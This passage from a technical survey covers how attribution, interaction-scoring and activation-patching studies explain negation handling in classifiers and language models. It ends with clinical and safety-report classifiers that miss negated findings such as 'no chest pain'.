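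The diagonal term here is only partly what Janizek and colleagues describe, a word's main effect after subtracting its interactions. "No" has no effect by itself in the combining model, yet its diagonal term is −1/4. The cross terms add up to −1/2, which is half of the interaction from the four-text formula. The other half is in the diagonal terms. A cross term of −1/4 therefore does not mean that negation removed a quarter of the keyword's effect.

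One example of negation compares two classifiers trained on SST film reviews. DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, had 91% accuracy. A convolutional network, an older design that looks for patterns in short runs of words, had 82%. For "this movie was not bad", DistilBERT predicted a positive review with 98.2% confidence, and the convolutional network predicted a negative one with 97.6% confidence. DistilBERT had a positive interaction between "not" and "bad", while the convolutional network had mostly negative interactions, such as "movie" with "not" and "movie" with "bad".

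The two predictions already show which model classified the sentence correctly. The interaction also shows that DistilBERT did not succeed merely by giving "not" a fixed positive value. But this is only one example, and Janizek and colleagues do not report how often either model showed the same pattern.

### When other words matter

In a longer text, the interaction between "no" and "fracture" can depend on which other words are present. The Shapley–Taylor index averages over these possibilities:

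1. Put the words of the text in a random order.
2. Keep the words that come before both "no" and "fracture" in that order, and blank out the rest.
3. Calculate the four-text interaction with those words in place.
4. Average the results over all possible orders.

A single word gets a simpler score, which is the change in output when that word is added to an empty text. The scores for all single words and pairs add up to the output for the full text minus the output for the empty text.

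Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, object that the single-word scores measure a word's effect only when it is added to the empty text, and that this distorts the pair scores too. Their method, also called Faith-Shap, fits word and pair scores so that their sums predict the model's output as closely as possible across all partial texts and match it exactly on the full and empty texts.

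The difference matters if a classifier has memorised a stock phrase. Suppose it raises its score by 1 for "fracture" and cancels this only when "no" and "evidence" are both present, as in "no evidence of fracture". With *e* for "evidence", the formula is *f* = *k* − *kne*. The two methods then give these scores:

| Method | "fracture" | "no" | "evidence" | Each of the three pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
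| Shapley–Taylor | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1/3 |
| Faith-Shap | 7/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | −1/2 |

Both sets of scores add up to 0, the correct output for the full phrase. To predict the output for "no fracture", we add the scores of the two words and their pair. This gives 2/3 with Shapley–Taylor and 5/6 with Faith-Shap, while the true output is 1. Over the six partial texts with one or two of the words, the squared errors add up to 1/3 for Shapley–Taylor and 1/6 for Faith-Shap.

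Faith-Shap is closer, but both methods give "no" and "fracture" a negative interaction even though this classifier is completely blind to the negation in "no fracture". An interaction score applies only to the text it was computed on, so a developer who finds a strong interaction in "no evidence of fracture" still has to test other ways of denying a fracture.

### Evidence from film reviews

The most systematic evidence about negation comes from an older type of network. Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, trained an LSTM, which reads a text one word at a time and keeps a running summary, on SST reviews of 2 to 52 words. It was 87.2% accurate. Their method, Contextual Decomposition, splits the summary at each step into a part that comes only from a chosen phrase and a part that involves other words. The first part gives the phrase its score. For a negated phrase, the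 interaction is:

interaction = score("isn't a bad film") − score("a bad film") − score("isn't")

Murdoch and colleagues searched the training reviews for phrases of fewer than ten words that began with a negation such as "not", "never" or "lacks". The interaction scores for phrases like "isn't a bad film" were clearly separate from those for phrases like "isn't very interesting", and both groups lay towards the extremes of the range for short phrases in general. When they calculated the scores by removing words instead, the two groups overlapped around zero.

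This is better evidence than a few selected sentences, because it covers every phrase that matched the search. It suggests that the LSTM did more than add a fixed amount for each negation word. However, the phrases came from the training data, so the network may have memorised some of them. The result is also a graph, with no count of how many negations the network missed.

Dhamdhere and colleagues calculated Shapley–Taylor scores for a convolutional network on 100 film reviews and published five examples that they found interesting. In "Aficionados of the whodunit won't be disappointed", the interaction for the negation was 0.778 of the total change in output. They could not run the full calculation on every word, so they first used integrated gradients to pick a few influential words and looked for interactions only among those.

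That first step can discard an important pair. Suppose a model of negative sentiment outputs 1 for "bad" alone, 1 for "not" alone, and 0 for "not bad". Its formula is *f* = *k* + *n* − 2*kn*, where *k* now stands for "bad". Along the path from the empty text, each word's gradient falls from 1 to −1 and averages 0. Both integrated-gradients scores are therefore 0, so the selection step would drop both words even though their interaction is −2.

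Chen, Zheng and Ji (2020), in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection*, used interactions to divide a text into phrases. Their method, HEDGE, splits the text where the two sides interact least and repeats this until only single words remain. At each stage it scores every piece by how strongly the classifier favours its predicted label when given that piece alone.

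In one positive review, BERT treated "not a bad" as a single important phrase and classified the review correctly. An LSTM showed no interaction among these words, and "bad" pushed it to the wrong label. The two models differed in the same way on a review with "never fails". Chen and colleagues also moved the words of each review's most important phrase to random positions. On SST, this lowered the probability of the predicted label by 12 percentage points for BERT and 2 for the LSTM. BERT evidently relied more on how words were arranged, but the test covered all kinds of phrases, not just negations.

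HEDGE has two weaknesses as a test for negation blindness. It calculates interactions from probabilities, so the cue shortcut could look like real combination. It also builds phrases from neighbouring words, so in "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great", a phrase can contain both the cue and the keyword only if it also contains everything between them.

Sikdar, Bhattacharya and Heese (2021), in *Integrated Directional Gradients*, scored the phrases in a sentence's grammatical structure. They trained XLNet and BERT classifiers on SST, Yelp and IMDB reviews. In one negative review, the opening words about a film being "literate and smart" counted as positive, but adding "it never took off" made the sentence negative. In another, "Nice atmosphere" was positive, but a complaint about a cheeseburger, which used "not", reversed this. The published results on negation are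 selected examples like these, with no overall figures.

The method's formula also raises doubt about whether it measures interaction at all. A phrase's raw score is the sum of its words' integrated-gradients scores, divided by a number that reflects the size of the change from the baseline. For "no fracture", the sum is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 in the combining model and 1 − 1 = 0 in the additive model. After the method takes absolute values and rescales them, the two models have identical scores for both words and for the phrase. The blind model, which ignores the negation, is the only one with a raw phrase score above zero, at about 0.71.

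### Why methods disagree about "bad" and "awful"

Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, separate two tasks that the earlier methods combine. Their method, Archipelago, first finds words that interact, using the square of the four-text interaction. It does this once with all the other words present and once with all of them blank, and averages the results. It then merges overlapping pairs into groups and scores each group by a simpler rule:

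group score = *f*(only the group's words) − *f*(blank text)

In the combining model, Archipelago puts "no" and "fracture" in one group with a score of 0. In the additive model, it detects no interaction and gives the words separate scores of −1 and 1.

The two kinds of score can have opposite signs. Tsang and colleagues show this with a sentence that Janizek and colleagues had used, which they simplify to "bad terrible awful horrible movie". Methods based on interaction, such as Shapley–Taylor, give "bad" and "awful" a positive score, while Archipelago gives the pair a negative one. Some invented raw scores for positive sentiment show how this happens, with 0 for a blank text:

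| Pair | First word alone | Second word alone | Both words | Interaction | Group score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "bad" and "awful" | −2 | −2 | −3 | +1 | −3 |
| "not" and "bad" | −0.5 | −2 | +1 | +3.5 | +1 |

"Bad" and "awful" each make a review more negative, but together they do so by less than the sum of their separate effects, so their interaction is positive. Janizek and colleagues call this saturation. The group score is negative because the pair still makes the review more negative than a blank text. Both numbers are correct, but the interaction of +1 does not mean that "bad" and "awful" are praise.

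The sign of an interaction is not enough to identify negation. In a severity classifier, "fracture" and "amputation" may also have a negative interaction, because either word alone brings the score close to its maximum. We can tell this saturation from negation by looking at the output for both words together. The score stays high for "fracture" and "amputation", but should fall to about the level of the empty text for "no fracture".

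Tsang and colleagues also compared methods on BERT by correlating each method's highest and lowest phrase scores with human ratings of the phrases' sentiment. The correlation was 0.84 for Archipelago, 0.74 for summed integrated gradients, 0.29 for Shapley–Taylor and 0.13 for Integrated Hessians. Archipelago's scores are therefore easier to interpret as sentiment, but this does not mean that Shapley–Taylor and Integrated Hessians are worse at detecting interactions, because they are not designed to measure a phrase's overall sentiment. In the combining model, "no fracture" has a total effect of 0 and an interaction of −1, and only the 0 would count as correct on a benchmark of this kind.

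### Cost, baselines and text length

A text of 20 words has 190 pairs of words, and one of 200 words has 19,900. Archipelago would need to run the classifier 422 times for the shorter text and 40,202 times for the longer one. Shapley-based methods can take much more computation. Janizek and colleagues estimated that one such method would take 1,000 hours to explain 1,000 examples with 500 inputs each, even with sampling. Their own method was slower than others for small inputs but scaled better.

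Searching so many pairs also produces false alarms. Tsang, Enouen and Liu (2021) warn of this problem with methods that test each combination separately, in *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction*. If random variation pushed 1% of the pairs in a 200-word report above the threshold for an interaction, about 199 pairs would seem to interact. A developer who wants to know whether "no" cancels "fracture" can avoid both problems by choosing that pair in advance and running the classifier on four texts.

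Choosing a baseline takes more care for pairs of words than for single words. If the baseline is the text "fracture", every cross term in Integrated Hessians is 0 because the keyword is the same in the baseline and the real text. Measuring an interaction between two words therefore requires a baseline that contains neither word.

Such a baseline usually consists of blanks, padding tokens or zero vectors, so interaction scores have the same problem with incomplete texts as occlusion, LIME and SHAP. Sikdar and colleagues present their method as an exception because it masks no words, but it relies on the same unnatural intermediate points as integrated gradients.

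When we choose the pair in advance, we can replace the keyword with a harmless word instead of a blank:

- "The worker suffered a fracture."
- "The worker suffered no fracture."
- "The worker suffered a delay."
- "The worker suffered no delay."

The four-text interaction is again the score for "no fracture", minus the scores for "a fracture" and "no delay", plus the score for "a delay". All four sentences are natural, but the result now depends on the choice of "delay". Repeating the test with several harmless words would show how much the result varies with that choice.

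Most of the published evidence on negation comes from short reviews, such as those in SST. Murdoch and colleagues also studied Yelp reviews, which average 160 words, but analyzed only texts of 40 words or fewer to save computing time. Chen and colleagues included the longer IMDB reviews, but used them to measure explanations in general rather than negation specifically. These experiments used models from 2021 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about how current models handle negation in long reports.

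In clinical notes, one negation cue may apply to a whole list, which is rare in film reviews. In "no fever, cough or rash", "no" should interact with all three symptoms. If a classifier applied the negation only to the first two, the interaction between "no" and "rash" would be close to 0, and "rash" would still raise the score. Testing "no" with each symptom separately would reveal this error, which a single score for the whole phrase could hide.

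## Experiments that alter a model's internal computation

Attribution and interaction scores describe how a classifier's output depends on its input words, but they do not show where inside the network "no" has its effect or where that effect is lost. To find out, researchers change a value inside the network while it processes a text and see what happens to the output.

### How activation patching works

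A transformer keeps one vector for each token, and each layer adds to that vector instead of replacing it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. After *L* layers, a token's vector is:

*h* = *E* + Σ (*A*ᵢ + *M*ᵢ)

Here *E* is the token's starting vector, *A*ᵢ is what attention adds in layer *i*, and *M*ᵢ is what the layer's small network, or MLP, adds. Attention in each layer consists of several parallel heads. Each head's own learned weights determine which tokens it copies from and what information it copies. In "no fracture", one head might copy information from "no" to "fracture" while the others copy something unrelated.

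Because the contributions add up, a researcher can replace one of them and let the rest of the network run as usual. In activation patching, the replacement comes from another text:

1. Run the model on "suffered a fracture" and store its internal vectors.
2. Run it on "suffered no fracture", but at one layer and one token insert the stored vector.
3. Let the later layers continue from there, and compare the new output with the two original ones.

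Suppose the raw severity scores are 3.0 for "a fracture" and −2.0 for "no fracture". Patching the vector at the word "fracture" in layer 6 raises the score for "no fracture" to 2.0. This restores 4 of the 5 points that the negation removed, or 80%, so most of the effect of "no" must have passed through that vector.

Patching gives stronger evidence of cause than an attribution score. An attribution score depends partly on the method's rule for dividing up the output, whereas patching changes the computation and lets researchers observe the new output. Patching also gives stronger causal evidence than a probe, a small classifier that tries to read some piece of information from a vector. Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) point out in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation* that a probe can show that a vector correlates with the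 information but not that the model uses it.

Patching results can be misleading because the patched network contains a mixture of values that no real text would produce, and because other components may compensate for the one that changed. Researchers therefore also patch randomly chosen components, which should have much less effect.

### Late attention that overrides a negation

*How Language Models Process Negation* used 162 questions in four wordings, which gave 648 pairs of prompts. For example, one prompt might be "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a", and the other would replace "indeed" with "not". For each pair, the researchers chose one right answer to each prompt, such as "frog" and "dog", and checked which of the two had the higher raw score. They tested six open models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters that had not been trained to follow instructions.

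| Model | Accuracy, positive prompts | Accuracy, negated prompts | Pairs where the scores shifted the right way | Accuracy, negated prompts, late attention disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 95.2% | 50.5% | 97.4% | 67.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 96.0% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 95.2% | 64.2% |
| Gemma-2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 97.5% | 66.1% |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 96.3% | 45.2% | 95.1% | 65.9% |
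| OLMo-2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 97.8% | 68.7% |

Negation almost always moved the scores towards the right answer, but often not far enough. The shift measure ignores the size of the change, so a pair counts as a shift in the right direction even if the lead of "frog" over "dog" falls only from 4 points to 3.9. A result of 95% on this measure is therefore compatible with a very low sensitivity to negation. Accuracy on negated prompts also depended a little on the choice of answers, rising to between 53% and 64% when the researchers averaged the scores of several right answers to each prompt.

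One experiment tested what limited the scores by restricting attention from a chosen layer onwards, so that a token could copy only from itself and from the first token, a start marker with no content. This intervention is fairly mild because, on average, the last token of a prompt already placed between 64% and 80% of its attention on itself and the start marker.

Accuracy on negated prompts rose in all six models, by 8 to 21 percentage points. Attention in the later layers had evidently been favouring words associated with the negated term, such as "frog" after "not an amphibian". The gains are somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose the best starting layer for each model using the same prompts. About a third of the answers were still wrong, on a test where guessing would get half right.

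Layers that help a model handle negation can be close to layers that hurt it. In Llama, restricting attention in a few layers around layer 14 (out of 32) sharply lowered accuracy on negated prompts. The same restriction around layer 17 raised accuracy, and in much later layers it made little difference.

The fault seems to begin early in pretraining. In published copies of OLMo-2 from different stages of training, accuracy on negated prompts first fell sharply and later partly recovered. The scores shifted in the right direction from an early stage.

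### Building "not Y" or suppressing "Y"

A model could complete "A substance that is not a gas is" in two ways. It could raise the scores of all substances and then lower those of gases, which the researchers call suppression. Or it could build a representation of "not a gas" that directly favours solids and liquids, which they call construction.

In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, a simple classifier applied to the activations at the last word of the negated phrase could detect almost perfectly by layer 4 whether the prompt contained a negation. This probe result shows only that the information had reached that word. Patching then showed that middle-layer attention carried the information to the end of the prompt.

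The researchers used the logit lens to see what that attention carried. This technique applies the model's final output weights to an internal vector, which gives a list of the words that the vector makes more or less likely. The attention output made "solid" more likely for "not gas", "America" more likely for "not in Asia", and "inland" more likely for "not located near the ocean".

A language model judged lists of the words that layers most favoured and most suppressed. In over 80% of examples, it identified a word related to "not Y" among the ten most favoured in at least one layer. In over 30%, it identified a word related to "Y" among the most suppressed. The researchers conclude that models both construct a representation of "not Y" and suppress "Y", but rely more on construction.

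The examples are convincing evidence that construction happens, but the two percentages are a poor measure of how much each process contributes. The search covered nine layers, which gives 90 favoured words per example, so some matches could be chance. Chance matches are more likely for "not in Asia" than for "in Asia" because far more words fit the former.

There is less evidence for the last step, from the representation to the answer. The researchers split the output of late MLPs into simpler components and inspected about 50 of them for each of 20 prompts. For eight of the prompts, they found components that promoted suitable answers. In the prompt about operating systems that are not open source, one component promoted "Windows" and ".exe".

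### Repeating the original answer

Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, studied questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?", where any city other than Madrid is a reasonable answer. They took questions from six existing benchmarks on facts, logical reasoning and images, and negated each with "not", "n't", "never" and "by no means". A language model then checked the grammar and meaning of every question and rejected 17%, most of which used "never". This left 105,048 examples.

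The main measure is how often a model repeats a correct answer when the question is negated:

| Model | Repeated its answer |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 71.1% |
| Gemma 3-4B | 60.9% |
| OLMo 3-7B | 54.0% |
| Gemma 3-12B | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 47.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.7% |
| Gemma 3-27B | 37.4% |

Requiring a correct first answer guards against missing knowledge, but a model could still misunderstand the question. The check on the questions deliberately accepted unnatural ones, and a model might treat the "not" in "What is not the capital of Spain?" as a mistake by the user.

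When models changed their answer, the new one was of the right type, such as another city in place of Madrid, in 87% to 98% of cases. Models repeated their original answer more often when they were more confident in it, although the strength of this relationship varied between models. In 42 of 44 combinations of model and benchmark, repetition was also more common when the original answer was the one the model gave most often to negated questions of that kind. For example, a model that tends to answer "Paris" to negated questions about capitals will do well when asked about Spain but badly when asked about France.

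### The path from the cue to the answer

Yoon and colleagues traced the computation mainly in Gemma 3-12B, using 1,540 pairs in which the model had answered the negated question appropriately. For each patch, they measured how far it moved the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities back toward its value for the original question. In the severity example, the patch moved it 80% of the way.

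Patching the direct path from the cue to the last token of the prompt moved the difference by only 1.3%. The path from the cue to words like "the capital of" had its largest effect in layers 8 to 11, at 15.1%. The path from those words to the last token peaked in layers 22 to 25, at 21.9%, as did the path from the remaining words. The negation therefore seems to reach the last token indirectly, by first changing the vectors of other words. Each figure comes from a separate experiment, so together they suggest this route but don't prove it is the only one.

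Negating a question shifts the vector at the last token in much the same direction for every question. The researchers subtracted each original question's vector from its negated version's vector. In layer 22, the average similarity of these differences to their mean was 0.85, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. If the vector already contained a specific alternative answer, such as "Paris", the differences should vary more between questions. The shared direction is more like a general signal that a negation is present.

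To test whether this direction matters, they subtracted it from the last token's vector:

*h*(altered) = *h*(negated) − *β* × *d*

Here *d* is the mean difference and *β* sets the strength of the subtraction. With *β* = 1 in layer 24, Gemma 3-12B gave its original answer in 41.8% of cases, compared with 4.6% without the subtraction.

The result is much weaker outside the Gemma models. In the main comparison, the same subtraction left Llama's rate of original answers at about 20% and raised Qwen's from 1% to 12%. Llama's scores did move 21% of the way back when the subtraction was made at an earlier layer and repeated as the model generated its answer, compared with 5% for Qwen. A single shared direction may therefore be a better description of how Gemma handles negation than of how language models in general handle it.

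### Suppressing "Madrid" and promoting "Paris"

Yoon and colleagues identify three changes in Gemma 3-12B after the signal arrives. Under negation, some attention heads copy less of the information from "Spain" that they normally use to look up the answer. Other heads copy more from words like "the capital of", which supports cities in general. Certain neurons in the MLPs then favour particular cities.

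If a component matters, restoring its value from the original question should bring back the original answer. Restoring five selected heads moved the scores 21.4% of the way back, compared with 2.1% for random heads. Restoring 256 selected neurons moved them 24.7% of the way back, compared with 0.1% for random neurons. Restoring both selected sets together gave 35.2%, so these components explain a substantial part of the change, but less than half.

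The neurons supposed to promote the alternative answer affected the outcome mostly by suppressing the original one. When the researchers doubled the neurons' response to negation, the log-probability of the original answer fell by 8.26, making it almost 4,000 times less likely. The alternative also became less likely, by a factor of about three.

The alternatives the model favours also depend little on which answer the question excludes. Within a category, negation shifted the model's preferences in a similar direction whatever the original answer was. This would explain why a model fails more often when its favourite alternative is the answer it must avoid.

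The same changes occur when the model fails, but they are weaker. In one layer 31 head, attention to words like "Spain" fell from 36.3% to 8.6% in successful cases and from 38.1% to 17.2% in failures. The researchers then took 606 cases in which the model repeated its answer and artificially strengthened the changes. After they removed what five suppression heads copied from those words, the model still repeated its answer in 94.9% of cases. Doubling the neurons' response lowered the rate to 58.6%, and doing both lowered it to 57.6%.

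Strengthening the correction fixes about two fifths of the failures, so weak correction is one cause of failure. It is less clear why the correction is too weak. Yoon and colleagues tested four models, and in none of them did the heads that retrieve the original answer support it more in failures than in successes. This is evidence against the explanation that confident answers survive because the heads retrieve them more strongly.

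### Training for a stronger correction

Yoon and colleagues used their diagnosis to design a training method, Adaptive Logit Inversion Training (ALiT). It takes the change that negation already causes in the model's raw scores and enlarges it:

target = *z*(original) + *β* × [*z*(negated) − *z*(original)]

Here *z* stands for the raw scores of all possible next tokens. The method uses the smallest *β*, from 1 up to a cap of 20, that puts some other token ahead of the original answer by a required margin. That margin is the original answer's lead over the runner-up when the question has no negation.

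Suppose "Madrid" scores 10 and "Paris" 6 in the original question, so the required margin is 4. Negation lowers "Madrid" by 1 and raises "Paris" by 1.5. Multiplying both changes by *β* = 3.2 gives targets of 6.8 for "Madrid" and 10.8 for "Paris", which differ by the required 4. If "Madrid" had scored only 7 in the original question, the required margin would be 1. The scores after negation would be 6 and 7.5, which already differ by more than 1, so *β* would stay at 1. Training then moves the model's scores towards the targets, with a penalty for changing its answers to questions without negation.

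The researchers trained Gemma 3-12B on factual questions from one of six benchmarks and tested it on the other five. They compared ALiT with three standard methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to give a specific alternative answer, taken from a similar question. Unlikelihood training only penalises the original answer, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model to prefer the alternative to the original.

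| Version | Changed its answer | Changed answers of the right type | Diversity of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.9% | 96.6% | 80.1% |
| ALiT | 85.0% | 97.6% | 76.3% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 86.5% | 99.1% | 39.1% |
| Unlikelihood training | 89.4% | 57.7% | 84.5% |
| DPO | 99.2% | 52.6% | 83.7% |

Multiplying the first two columns gives the share of questions with a new answer of the right type, which is about 83% for ALiT, 86% for supervised fine-tuning and 52% for the other two. Supervised fine-tuning does slightly better than ALiT here, but its low diversity shows that it makes the model rely on a few stock answers. ALiT had little effect on general ability, as the average score over four unrelated benchmarks fell only from 78.0% to 77.7%.

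A model that relies on a stock answer fails when that answer is the one to avoid. In those cases, supervised fine-tuning reduced the share of changed answers from 34.2% to 18.8%, while ALiT raised it to 40.2%. ALiT therefore reduces the dependence on stock answers but does not remove it. ALiT's figure for all other cases was only 67.1%, so this breakdown must weight the questions differently from the table.

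The results show that the method works, but they are weaker evidence for the diagnosis behind it. None of the three rival methods uses ALiT's targets with a fixed margin, so the comparison cannot show whether adjusting for confidence improved the results. Every negation in the benchmark also applies to what the question asks, so a model could do well by changing its answer whenever a cue appears. In a severity classifier, that behavior would be the cue shortcut.

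### Where the two accounts agree and differ

| | *How Language Models Process Negation* | Yoon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Typical prompt | "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" | "What is not the capital of Spain?" |
| Models traced in most detail | Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B | Gemma 3-12B |
| Source of the new answer | A representation of "not Y" | The answer's category, plus favourite members of it |
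| Main cause of failure | Late attention favours words linked to "Y" | The correction is too weak |
| Errors left after the internal change | 31% to 36% of all negated prompts | 54% to 67% of repeated answers |

Both studies find that the negation cue first affects other words, that middle layers then carry the result to the end of the prompt, and that suppression and promotion operate together. In both, a wrong answer does not mean that the model ignored the negation, because the internal response is often present but outweighed.

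They disagree about where the new answer comes from, and differences between the prompts may explain much of this. "Not a gas" leaves two familiar groups, solids and liquids, which a model could easily represent, whereas "Not the capital of Spain" leaves thousands of cities. With no obvious representation to construct, a model may default to a city it already tends to produce.

The explanations of failure are compatible too. An attention head that keeps retrieving "Madrid" after a negation could count as a harmful shortcut or as incomplete suppression. But disabling all late attention helped considerably in the first study, while removing what five heads copied from words like "Spain" barely helped in the second. Perhaps many heads contribute to the retrieval, or the two kinds of prompt depend on different heads. Running both interventions on the same model and prompts would help settle this.

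Negation blindness in a severity classifier resembles the second kind of failure in that "no fracture" rules out one finding, just as "not the capital of Spain" rules out one city. It differs in that the classifier only has to lower a score, not find a replacement for the fracture.

### Evidence from GPT-2 and CLIP

Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, looked for negation in a much smaller and older text generator. They built 12,000 pairs of sentences and calculated:

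score = log *P*(word after the affirmative text) − log *P*(same word after the negated text)

The study counts a positive score as a failure, but a positive score means that "not" made the word less likely. That is correct behavior when the word makes the affirmative sentence true, as "France" does after "Paris is the capital of". The study reports a failure rate of 100% for sentences about capitals. Their average score of 2.04 means that the word was about eight times as likely without the negation, which is better evidence of sensitivity to negation than of failure.

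Patching pointed to a few heads in layers 4 to 6 of the 12-layer model. Switching them off raised the score on the study's own sentences, while switching off random heads had little effect, so these heads evidently matter for the predictions. But a higher score means a larger gap between the affirmative and negated texts, so the result is hard to interpret as a loss of sensitivity to negation. On a separate set of 360 pairs, switching the heads off lowered the score only slightly, from 0.762 to 0.755. The study is therefore weak evidence that these heads carry out negation.

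One observation suggests that GPT-2 changes its representation of the negated word itself. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) followed the sentence "You never fail" through the layers, and the internal sentiment of "fail" moved from negative to positive. This was a visualisation of one prompt, without any intervention.

CLIP is closer to a classifier than models that generate text are, because it outputs a score for how well a text matches an image. In *How and where does CLIP process negation?*, Quantmeyer, Mosteiro and Gatt (2024) paired each picture with two captions, such as "There are giraffes" and "There are no giraffes". CLIP scored the correct caption higher 68.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

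Researchers copied single vectors from CLIP's run on the negated caption into its run on the affirmative one, using cases that CLIP got right. In the first three layers, only the vector for "no" had much effect. In layer 4 the effect moved to the last two tokens of the caption, and by the final layers it was almost entirely in the last one. As in the larger models, the information moved away from the negation word early and ended up in the vector that determines the output.

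Only 8% of the attention heads in CLIP's text encoder attended noticeably more to "no" than to a neutral word in the same position. Most were in early layers, and the strongest was in layer 4, where the information moved. These heads behaved the same way whether or not CLIP chose the right caption. A model can attend to "no" and still get the negation wrong, so high attention on that word is not evidence that a classifier handled the negation correctly.

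Some of CLIP's errors may have had little to do with language. It did better when the object was large in the picture, and its accuracy was 85% after the researchers removed images with small objects.

### Whether fine-tuned classifiers fail in the same way

Most of these models complete text, and CLIP matches text to images. A fine-tuned classifier might fail differently. Its final weights come from training on a small labelled dataset, which may do little to train the model to handle negation. Many classifiers are also built on BERT, in which every token can draw on the words after it. In Llama and GPT-2, a token can draw only on earlier words, so "ruled out" cannot change the vector for "fracture" in "fracture ruled out".

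Researchers have traced shortcuts based on actors' names inside a classifier, but the closest known tests for negation come from natural language inference. Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on SNLI and tested it on pairs of sentences that differed in one word. For example, "The children are holding flowers" implies "The children are holding plants." Adding "not" to both sentences reverses the implication, because children who are not holding plants cannot be holding flowers.

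BERT correctly classified 94.4% of sentence pairs without negation but only 2.2% of pairs with it. A model that ignored "not" would get nearly all the negated pairs wrong, so this is one of the clearest cases of negation blindness in a fine-tuned classifier. The SNLI training data had only 38 examples with a negation in both sentences, but adding a dataset with about 18,000 more hardly changed the result, perhaps because few of them required this kind of reasoning. Further training on suitable negated examples raised accuracy on the negated pairs to 90.0%, even though those examples did not contain the words that differed between the two sentences in each test pair.

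The researchers then patched the retrained model by swapping the changed word's layer 3 vector between every pair of examples, about 7 million swaps in total. If the vector stores how the two words are related, the output should change predictably. It did so throughout four groups, the largest of which contained 98 of the 2,678 examples.

In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) got a much cleaner result for a BERT model trained on the same task. They searched for directions in the special token's vector instead of swapping whole vectors. In layer 9, one set of 256 directions represented the presence of "not" and another set represented the two words. Swapping either set changed the output as predicted every time. The search used the same data as the evaluation, which makes a perfect score easier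 to reach. Still, the result suggests that a classifier can store the negation and the keyword separately and combine them in its last layers.

Both experiments used models that had learned the task. Neither team patched the version that scored 2.2%, so where that version lost the negation is unknown. "Not" might never have affected the changed word, or later layers might have overridden its effect, as in the text generators.

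Ordinary patching needs a difference between the scores of two inputs to restore, so it would not easily settle this. If a blind classifier gives "a fracture" a score of 3.0 and "no fracture" a score of 2.9, the whole difference is 0.1, and a meaningless change of 0.05 would look like half the effect. Quantmeyer and colleagues raise the same problem for cases that CLIP gets wrong.

Researchers could patch between two copies of the classifier, one blind to negation and one retrained to handle it. They would run both on "no fracture" and insert vectors from the retrained copy into the blind one, layer by layer. If the fracture score falls when they insert an early vector for "fracture", the blind copy's later layers can use a negation that its early layers fail to supply. If the score falls only when they replace vectors near the output, the fault is in the later layers. They would need to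 make the same swaps with "a fracture", where the score should stay high, to check that the two copies' vectors are compatible.

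## Classifiers that assess risk from clinical and safety reports

The severity classifier in the earlier examples is invented, but researchers have built similar systems for hospital incident reports, clinical-trial reports and patient notes. These texts contain many negated mentions because their writers record what they checked for and did not find. A nurse who finds a patient on the floor writes "no injuries", and a psychiatrist writes "denies suicidal ideation" after asking about it. An admission note often goes through the body system by system and lists many problems the patient does not have.

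Risk scores often determine which case a person looks at first. *Machine Learning to Prioritize High-Severity Patient Safety Events for Institutional Investigation* (Chen, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes a model designed to rank new incident reports for specialists in a Canadian health system. The specialists screen the reports and pass the most worrying ones to a committee, which decides how severe each event was. The US Department of Veterans Affairs uses a risk score called REACH-VET to choose which patients get extra monitoring. *Comparative Evaluation of Pretrained Large Language Models for Suicide Risk Prediction* (Levy, Levis and colleagues, 2026) tested how well clinical notes could predict suicide among patients with similar REACH-VET scores. People make the final decision in both settings, but a low-ranked case may wait a long time for attention.

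### Error analyses that mention negation

Chopard, Treder and colleagues (2021), in *Text Mining of Adverse Events in Clinical Trials*, give clear examples of a safety classifier that missed simple negations. They used 286 reports of serious adverse events (harmful medical events during a trial), which came from six trials and averaged 37 tokens. A dictionary program first found mentions of diseases, symptoms and injuries. A fine-tuned BERT model then received one of these terms with the whole report and classified the term as an adverse event or as something else, such as a past illness or a finding recorded as absent.

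One report mentioned back pain and then "no chest pain or dyspnea" (shortness of breath). The model classified both chest pain and dyspnea as adverse events. It made the same mistake with both conditions in "no pleural effusion disorder or pneumothorax". Distance from the word "no" can't explain all of these errors, because it comes directly before the first condition in each list.

The same model also made the opposite mistake. It rejected an infection in a patient who had "not commenced chemotherapy", apparently because it applied "not" to the infection. This looks like the cue shortcut, although Chopard and colleagues did not check by rerunning the report without "not".

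They also give no count of negation errors, but the total number of errors can be calculated from their accuracy figures. BERT classified 995 terms, of which 659 were adverse events and 336 were not. Its precision (the share of flagged terms that were correct) was 0.865 and its recall (the share of real adverse events that it flagged) was 0.897, so it wrongly flagged about 92 terms and missed about 68 adverse events. The small dataset may partly explain these errors. In each round of training, the model had only about 270 examples of terms that were not adverse events, and these included past illnesses as well as negated findings.

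A much simpler model made a similar mistake in maternity care. For *A Natural Language Processing Approach to Identify Negative Patient Descriptors*, Tabaie, Thomas and colleagues (2025) searched the notes of 9,302 patients for words that describe a patient negatively, such as "combative". Two experts labelled 1,874 sentences, and a logistic regression model was trained on 80% of them. When tested on the rest, it wrongly flagged "no anxiety, depression, or agitation" as a negative description.

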